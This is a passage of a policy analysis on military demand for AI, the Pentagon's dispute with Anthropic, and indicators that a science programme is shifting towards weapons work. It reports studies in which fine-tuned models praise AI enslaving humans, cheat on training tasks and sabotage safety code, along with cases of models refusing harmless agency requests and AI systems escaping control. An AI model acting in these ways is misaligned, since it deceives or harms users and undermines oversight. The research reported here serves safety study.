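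A national project would probably change the general models more than it would change the list of military uses. The government already wants AI for drones, battle planning, intelligence and nuclear weapons. But it has limited influence over how companies train their models, because the $800 million ceiling on the four contracts is less than 0.3% of what the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025 alone. If the government provided most of the funding, it could make military tasks a goal of training and decide whether civilians got the results.

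The Genesis Mission suggests that the government has most reason to build models itself where the data or the intended uses are secret. Companies already compete to sell general models for ordinary work, but none can freely train on the records of classified nuclear tests. Few have the Energy Department's data on particle collisions or radioactive waste either, so government ownership of the data can lead to civilian models as well as military ones.

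## Does demand for offensive capability conflict with safety training?

Military demand for offensive AI conflicts with safety training because developers train their models to refuse many requests for help with attacks. The conflict doesn't extend to all offensive work, however. Anthropic was already letting the US military use its models for offensive hacking when the two fell out in 2026 over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. There is also little evidence that training a model openly for authorised military work would make it behave badly elsewhere. Time pressure is a harder problem, because a government that fears losing a race has a reason to cut safety testing short.

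### How safety training works

A language model trained only to predict text will continue a bomb recipe as readily as a cake recipe. Developers therefore train it further, usually with several methods.

Developers begin safety training by collecting good answers to thousands of requests, including polite refusals, written by people or other models. They then train the model to produce similar answers.

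The developer then uses feedback to refine the model. Raters compare two answers to the same request, and the developer trains a separate "reward model" to predict which one they will prefer. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a two-point lead for A means about 88%. The developer adjusts the main model until its answers score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

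Many developers also write down the principles they want a model to follow. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. A model can criticise and revise its drafts using these principles, and the developer can then train it on the revisions, which requires fewer human raters.

Safety training changes the model's weights, so its effects remain when the model is copied or moved. Filters are separate programs that read requests and answers and can block them, and they work only if whoever runs the model keeps them on. The British tests of AI hacking, for example, ran with safeguards off.

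Safety training does not give a model rules that it always obeys, so the model may help with something harmful or refuse something harmless. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Questions about dangerous diseases are routine at the agency but can look alarming when anyone else asks them. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

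### Claude Gov

Intelligence officers and soldiers have the same difficulty, because much of their lawful work looks like something a civilian should not be doing. Anthropic announced a set of models for them in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" but went through the same safety testing as the company's other models.

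The fullest public account of their safeguards comes from a lawsuit. The table draws on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and on the company's announcement for the point about refusals.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to follow human values and intentions | Adapted so that the model refuses less with classified material |
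| Filters | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Full list of banned uses | Allows offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis; bans lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

The two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the bans. Anthropic, a developer known for its caution, had therefore met most of the military demand by adapting a commercial product, and the Pentagon had given it a top-secret facility clearance while the bans were in force. This counts against the idea that safety training and offensive work are incompatible.

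### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise declare the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

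The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Amodei thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI enabled surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He accepted that military decisions belong to the government and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

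The Pentagon's best argument is about control. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must rest with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. As an example, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic's leaders told a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans, a call no commander would want to make during a battle.

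Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

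Michael's point about the phone call is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but it does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said it accepted use for all lawful purposes, with contract terms that tied autonomous weapons and surveillance to existing law and Pentagon policy. It also kept control of its filters by running the models on cloud servers. In a leaked memo that the court order describes, Amodei called the agreement's "safety layer" "safety theater".

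Anthropic's contract would have banned some uses that the law allows, while OpenAI's mostly relies on the law. But a filter run by the supplier can block a request in the middle of a mission, which a contract cannot do. If the Pentagon mainly feared interruption, OpenAI's terms do not obviously reduce that risk.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that the government had no sound basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model.

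Much of her evidence was the government's own behaviour. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger. The day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in writing that "we are very close here", referring to their draft contract. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

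The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other designation, made under a 2018 law on supply chain security. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1.

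The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the risk need not involve a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

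Anthropic had replied that it could not switch Claude off. In San Francisco, it submitted unrebutted evidence that a deployed model never changes and that the company could not access it. The majority focused instead on the next version. The judges wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", and Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training.

This reasoning makes a developer's control over training a possible security risk, even if the developer has never misused that control. It applies less well to another of the majority's worries, "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version of Claude before they approve it, so a new version does not arrive in the middle of a battle. Tests can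 miss an unwanted refusal in any company's model. The judges' descriptions of Claude at the hearing in May would also fit the models that replaced it. Katsas called it "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion, and did not think it covered a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. The CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns the law into "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement".

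On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

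While the ruling stands, a company that wants Pentagon business has a strong reason to avoid restrictions that officials dislike, and perhaps to train its military models to refuse less. The ruling does not forbid safety training, and Anthropic can still train Claude as it likes.

A national project would remove the supplier from this dispute. Officials would decide what the model should refuse, and people inside the government who disagreed would have no contract to enforce. The public might never hear about the disagreement, since much of what outsiders know about Claude Gov's safeguards came out because a private company sued.

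### Can training for attack spoil a model's behaviour elsewhere?

Training a model for one kind of harmful work might also change it in unintended ways. The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or violence.

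They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions chosen to show the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

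The controls are the results most relevant to military work. Training on secure code did no damage. In another control, the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security, and the broad misbehaviour largely vanished. Because the model learned to write the same flawed code in both cases, the code alone cannot have caused the problem. A likely explanation is that giving a teacher insecure code on request is helpful, whereas someone who secretly gives it to a user is probably malicious, and the model learned to act like such a person.

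Betley and colleagues also compared their model with one trained to accept harmful requests. That model refused less than theirs but showed much less of the broader misbehaviour. A model such as Claude Gov can therefore refuse less without becoming generally malicious.

In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same pattern by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. The same month, OpenAI researchers traced the effect to patterns inside the model that resembled a villainous character, and found that training on a few hundred good examples could restore normal behaviour. A version of the original study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

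An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 comes closest to how companies train their models. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during training. It then misbehaved in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Like the security class result, this suggests that a model generalises from what an action implies about whoever takes it.

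An armed force that trained a model to find and exploit software flaws, and made clear in the training data that the work was authorised, should therefore expect fewer side effects than the 20% figure suggests. Some doubt remains because a strike on a power station or an air defence crew hurts people, unlike a security class. None of these experiments involved training a model to help kill people under lawful orders, so we cannot tell from them whether authorisation would protect its other behaviour equally well.

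Secrecy could weaken the protection, because intelligence agencies often tell staff only what they need to know, and an agency that treated its model the same way might leave the legitimate purpose out of the training data. The examples would then look more like Betley's original ones, in which the assistant does something harmful for no stated reason. Work that requires a model to deceive its own users would be riskier still. These experiments did not test Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's separate concern that training AI to defeat a powerful enemy might lead it to seek power for itself.

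### A three-month delay

Aschenbrenner's greatest fear is that, just before an intelligence explosion, China will steal an American model that can automate AI research. In his scenario, the project's leaders face a dilemma because safety researchers want to delay the next step for three months, but China has a copy of the model and will not wait.

The theft matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the project has a 10% chance of losing control of its next system if it goes ahead now and a 4% chance if it waits. If China had no copy, waiting would cut the risk of disaster by six percentage points.

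If China has a copy and races ahead, its system also has a 10% chance of escaping control. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system escapes is 19% without the American delay and about 14% with it, a reduction of a little over five percentage points. But the systems descend from the same model and may share the same flaw. If every flaw that would let the American system escape would also let the Chinese one escape, the overall risk is 10% whether or not the Americans wait.

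| Illustrative chance that some system escapes control | Go ahead now | Wait three months | Benefit of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has no copy | 10% | 4% | 6 points |
| China has a copy; independent risks | 19% | 14% | 5 points |
| China has a copy; the same flaws | 10% | 10% | None |

The theft also makes waiting more dangerous. If AI had made research ten times faster, a three-month delay would give China two and a half years' worth of progress. If officials think this adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a decisive Chinese victory, then even if the risks are independent, they should wait only if they consider such a victory at most about a quarter as bad as losing control of AI. Officials whose project exists because defeat by China is intolerable are unlikely to consider it that much less bad.

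The dilemma is real, but Aschenbrenner's leaders would have more than two options. A country that steals a model still needs the chips to run it. If the United States had three times China's computing power, and research sped up in proportion, it could make up a three-month delay within six weeks of the delay ending. Research rarely speeds up in proportion to computing power, but a large lead would still make a delay easier to make up.

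American leaders could also tell China about the flaw. If the same flaw could let China's system escape control, Americans would be safer once Chinese engineers fixed it. Leaders of a project founded for military superiority would find it hard to give this warning, because it might also help China improve its model. Giving it would be easier if the two governments had already agreed on how to exchange such warnings.

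Aschenbrenner's own remedy is to prevent the theft, which would keep the delay useful as well as affordable.

### What armed forces need from safety training

Developers use safety training to teach models to refuse some requests, but also to follow instructions, stop when told to, admit uncertainty and ignore commands that an attacker has hidden in a document. Armed forces need all of these behaviors at least as much as civilians do. For example, an enemy could use forged messages to turn a model that obeyed them against the forces using it.

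They also need systems that work outside the laboratory. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that unreliable AI weapons threaten military effectiveness as well as civilians. Their main concern is brittleness, a rapid fall in performance when conditions differ from those in training. A targeting model trained in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. Engineers who keep adjusting a weapon to pass trials in Europe might unknowingly make it worse in the tropics, even if its training data covered both.

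This is the strongest reply to the claim that military demand must undermine safety, because a general who understood these failures would pay for more testing. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues also give reasons that might not happen: the failures are hard to detect in peacetime, no binding standards govern how states test such systems, and officials who are unsure how much AI weapons matter may overestimate their importance to avoid falling behind. Hegseth's order to make new models available within 30 days of their public release leaves little time to find a failure that appears only in desert conditions.

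The remaining conflict is over refusing the military's own orders. But armed forces do not want complete obedience from people. American soldiers must refuse plainly unlawful orders, and an army that depends on thousands of them is hard to turn against its own citizens. Amodei fears that a drone army controlled by a handful of people would remove that check. A military model could also refuse unlawful orders, but commanders would then have to trust it to judge orders correctly in combat. Anthropic doubts that Claude is reliable enough to fight without human supervision.

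Developers can also limit what a model is able to do, instead of training it to refuse. A company could leave material on cyberattacks out of the training data. The model would probably become worse at hacking, but it might keep much of the skill, because a lot of hacking is ordinary programming. Leaving out this material could also make the model worse at defence, since a description of a software flaw helps a model fix the flaw as well as exploit it.

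A project that sought superiority over China would have no reason to make such a cut in the government's own model, though it could still make one in the version it sold to the public.

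## How could outsiders detect a shift towards weapons work?

Outsiders are most likely to detect a shift towards weapons work by comparing a programme's users, milestones and contracts at two or more dates. Budget totals are easier to find but are weaker evidence, because they also change for reasons unrelated to any one programme. Based on the public record by December 2026, the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme for science, met one of the nine indicators below and did not meet two. Whether it met the other six was unknown.

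### Nine indicators

The thresholds in the third column are matters of judgment. An observer should set them before looking at the data, because almost any programme can look suspicious to someone who chooses the test afterwards.

| What to measure | Where the data are | Change that would count | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the programme's money from defence accounts | Budget requests, spending laws, award lists | A rise in two successive enacted budgets | A one-off law, or a transfer between offices |
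| Stage of research, from basic science to fielding | The Pentagon's yearly list of research lines | A project moves from research to prototypes or systems in service | The technology has matured, including for office use |
| Who leads and who works there | Appointments, job advertisements, departures | Defence officials replace scientists; ordinary research jobs start to require clearances | Protection against theft; better pay elsewhere |
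| Secrecy | Journal databases, orders, budget documents | Papers per researcher halve and stay low; new classified annexes | Company partners want confidentiality |
| First users | Announcements, access rules | Military users get new models, or results from them, before civilians | Military users were ready sooner |
| Computing time by purpose | Supercomputer allocations, reports to Congress | The defence share grows while civilian requests go unmet | One large, temporary job |
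| Milestones and tests | Programme plans, test announcements | Military tests replace civilian goals | The military test was easier to stage |
| Contract terms on permitted use | Contracts, court records, information requests | A new contract allows weapons or surveillance work that the old one banned | A standard clause for all agencies |
| Published rules of model behaviour | Developers' policies and model specifications | A ban on weapons work disappears | A rewrite for clarity, or to allow defensive work |

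### Following the money

The Energy Department's budget request for fiscal 2027 looks at first like strong evidence of a shift towards weapons work. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) lists a 29% increase for the NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency. Its weapons activities would get 35% more and its non-proliferation work 1% more. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE FY 2027 Budget Brief*, the department would receive $53.9 billion in total, so the NNSA's share would rise from about 52% to 61%. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*, calculates that the rest of the department would lose 11%.

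Much of this has an innocent explanation. Congress gave the NNSA's weapons activities another $3.9 billion for fiscal 2026 in a separate law. Including that money, funding for weapons activities would grow by 13%, not 35%. The request is also only a proposal, and a House committee recommended a 7% rise for the NNSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*.

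The cut to civilian science is partly a transfer. The department's Office of Science would lose $1.1 billion, but the White House wanted to move $1.2 billion from it to a new office for AI and quantum technology, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The House bill left the new office unfunded and gave the Office of Science more than it had in 2026. None of these totals lists AI spending separately from the department's other spending.

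The Pentagon's research budget is more useful because it sorts projects by stage. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists the codes as 6.1 for basic research, 6.2 for applied research, 6.3 for advanced technology development, 6.4 for prototypes, 6.5 for the development of complete systems, 6.6 for management, 6.7 for upgrades to systems that are in service or approved for full production, and 6.8 for software pilots. Work coded 6.1 to 6.3 builds knowledge for future weapons, while work coded 6.4, 6.5 or 6.7 serves current or near-term military needs.

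Anyone can look up the code for each unclassified line in the "Act" column of the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Readers can check the R-1 totals against those for the same categories in *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*, published by the National Science Foundation's statistics centre. The table gives the R-1 totals and the shares calculated from them.

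| Pentagon research and development | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $143.3bn | $210.4bn | $343.7bn |
| Basic research | $2.7bn | $2.4bn | $2.1bn |
| Codes 6.1 to 6.3, share of total | 13% | 13% | 7% |
| Prototypes | $35.7bn | $42.4bn | $103.8bn |
| Classified programmes | $35.3bn | $37.2bn | $58.7bn |
| Classified programmes, share of total | 25% | 18% | 17% |

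The request would move money towards fielding, but how much depends on Congress. Over a third of the 2027 total is "mandatory" money from outside the annual defence appropriations. Without it, the early stages would make up 11.5% of the total instead of 7%. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* puts $102.5 billion under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", a heading broad enough to cover almost any military use of AI.

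A fall in government funding for early research may also mean that companies are paying for it instead. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* (2026) reports that technology firms are more willing to spend their own money. Readers should check what "research" covers in that headline, since the R-1 total for research, development and testing would rise by 63%.

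Labels can also mislead. In fiscal 2026 the Army had three early-stage budget lines with "artificial intelligence" in their names, totaling $68 million. The 2027 request has nothing for any of them. The Army may be giving up this research, but it may equally be continuing it under other names. Autonomous systems had no separate budget category before fiscal 2026, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, so that year's request can't be compared with an earlier official total. ARPA's managers also changed how they described their AI work after the Mansfield Amendment, which is a reason to trust a project's tests and users more than its title.

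### Why some signs are weak

Katzke and Futerman draw on a theory of arms control by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which helps explain which indicators are most useful. The theory describes dual-use technologies by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. Inspectors have to see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and what they see is more likely to reveal other secrets when the technology is widely used.

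A general AI model can use the same weights and chips to design a medicine or a part for a warhead, so chip purchases, the size of a data centre and test scores are poor evidence of whether a project has shifted towards weapons work. Records of what people asked the model to do would be much better evidence. But those records could also reveal which weapons the government is developing and where it is having trouble, so officials have a good reason to withhold them.

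Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than most AI, partly because the economy would not yet depend on it. Its huge data centres would help outsiders detect it, but would help them much less in working out how its owners meant to use the superintelligence.

The better indicators of a shift towards weapons work are decisions that managers have to make when a programme's purpose changes, such as which test to use, who the first users will be and which uses a contract permits. These decisions can differ even when the model is the same.

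Published rules are weaker evidence than contracts because a company can make exceptions for one customer, as Anthropic did when it let the government use Claude for offensive hacking. A change in published rules can also be ambiguous. When OpenAI dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, it kept a ban on developing weapons and pointed to its work with DARPA on cyber defence.

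Staffing is ambiguous evidence too, since even a purely civilian AGI project might require security clearances to stop spies from stealing its model. Outsiders could learn more from departures if people explained why they left, but those who worked on secret projects often can't. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers and a channel for staff to raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative. Those concerns would go to the project's own leaders and auditors, so outsiders would learn little unless Congress also received them, or at least a count of them. The channel is meant for safety risks, so someone who objected only to weapons work might not be able to use it.

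### What the public cannot see

The R-1 gives a total for classified programmes but doesn't list their purposes. That total would rise by 58% in 2027, but its share of the research budget would fall slightly because the rest of the budget would grow faster. Neither figure shows how much of the money is for AI.

Federal agencies also publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reports that the 2025 inventories list about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before. None comes from the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, which runs the process, exempts them in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026).

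Other agencies have to file inventories, but they can leave out AI that forms part of a national security system. They can also leave out most basic and applied research, unless it is meant to produce a tool for the agency or already affects decisions about people. Much of Genesis could be missing from the inventories because the weapons work would be exempt as national security and the science as research. A short or unchanged list from the Energy Department would be almost no evidence for or against a shift towards weapons work.

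Under the guidance, an agency that stops using a system has to list it as "retired" for a year, but it can delete one that no longer meets the criteria for inclusion. If an entry disappears without ever being marked as retired, the system may have become part of a national security system. The agency may also have reclassified it as research or moved it to the shared list of common office tools, so outsiders would need to ask why the entry disappeared.

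A congressional committee could also ask how many AI uses agencies withhold from the public list each year, without asking what they are. Agencies can withhold a use if disclosure would conflict with the law, but they still have to report it to OMB and mark it as withheld. The Pentagon's exemption is also partial. OMB's list of deadlines excuses only the intelligence agencies from publishing summaries of waivers, which let an agency skip some of the required precautions for a risky AI system.

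### How much one sign is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a programme is shifting towards weapons, then learns that its department's defence budget has risen. Such budgets might rise in 70% of cases with a real shift (the true-positive rate) and in 40% of cases without one (the false-positive rate). Out of 100 similar programmes, 20 would be shifting. Budgets would rise for 14 of those 20 and for 32 of the other 80, making 46 in total. The updated probability of a shift is therefore 14 out of 46, or about 30%.

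If the prior probability of a shift is *p*, and a sign has a true-positive rate *t* and a false-positive rate *f*, the probability of a shift after seeing the sign is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If three independent signs of the same quality appear, the analyst cubes both rates, which gives about 34% and 6%, and the probability rises to 57%.

Real signs are rarely independent. A general military build-up could increase the defence budget, the classified budget and the number of jobs that require clearances at once. If the three always rose together, seeing all of them would provide no more evidence than seeing one, and the probability would stay at 30%.

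The absence of a sign is also evidence. An analyst who checks three of these indicators and finds only two should put the probability of a shift at 28%, slightly lower than for one sign alone. Reporting only the signs that were found can make a programme seem to be shifting towards weapons work when it isn't. If there were nine independent indicators, each with a 40% false-positive rate, a programme that was not shifting would have a 77% chance of meeting at least three.

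An indicator that rarely gives a false alarm is more useful than several that often do. Suppose managers replace a civilian milestone with a military test in 40% of real shifts but in 5% of other cases. Seeing this once would raise the probability of a shift from 20% to 67%, more than the three weaker signs combined. All these rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, but an analyst who writes down rough guesses at least has to consider how often a sign appears for innocent reasons.

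### The Genesis Mission

The clearest sign of a military emphasis in Genesis is its first result. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its weapons laboratories had designed with AI and partly 3D-printed. Scientists had dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an Army proving ground in Utah in May. The NNSA called it "the first tangible demonstration of the platform" and reported that it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional methods. The agency did not say what such a vehicle might carry.

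Aires Tide meets the first-user indicator, but the weapons laboratories had their own supercomputers and factory and may have been ready first for that reason. If they would have been first in 50% of cases without a shift and 70% of cases with one, this result would raise a 20% prior probability of a shift only to 26%. Weapons work was also part of Genesis from the start. Aires Tide is therefore a baseline for later comparisons, and a second and third military result before any major civilian one would be stronger evidence of a shift.

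The programme's leadership and staffing are evidence against a shift towards weapons work. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, runs the programme. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship. The department also has a $1 billion research partnership with Japan, with joint teams working on subjects such as fusion and particle physics, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors. A closed weapons programme would be unlikely to include foreign scientists, although the NNSA could keep its own part closed.

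The money is harder to follow. The DOE Office of Science's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* makes AI, particularly Genesis, a primary focus of the civilian science budget. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the programme, and even if those reports are right, they would not show that the money went to weapons. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies have also put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into the Genesis consortium. Such contributions do not pass through government accounts, so a search of the budget would miss whatever they support.

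Outsiders could look for a shift by counting projects. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) describes the work as covering energy, discovery science and national security, and the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects. A researcher could sort all 297 by who does the work and who will use it, then sort the next year's projects the same way. Comparing the military share across different lists would be misleading. IFP points out that the department's call for applications named 21 priority areas that only partly match its 26 challenges, so a change in that share could come entirely from the switch between lists.

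| Indicator | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money from defence accounts | Unknown | No comparable split for two successive years |
| Stage of research | Unknown | The Pentagon's codes do not cover Energy Department money |
| Leaders and staff | Not met | A science official leads; new money for young researchers |
| Secrecy | Unknown | The programme is too new to have a normal publication rate |
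| First users | Met | The weapons laboratories produced the first demonstration |
| Computing time by purpose | Unknown | Aires Tide used two NNSA supercomputers; no breakdown of hours across the programme |
| Milestones and tests | Not met | The civilian goals remain alongside the weapons goals |
| Contract terms on permitted use | Unknown | Public accounts cover what companies contribute, not the limits on use |
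| Published rules of model behaviour | Unknown | Each company has its own rules, and contracts may contain exceptions |

Congress may get a chance to fill some of these gaps. Gil wants a bipartisan law to make Genesis permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Legislators could make their support conditional on a yearly report that shows how money and computing hours are split between civilian and defence work, counts publications, and records when each group of users first got access to a new model. The weapons laboratories could give committees the sensitive details in a classified version, and the public version could keep the totals.
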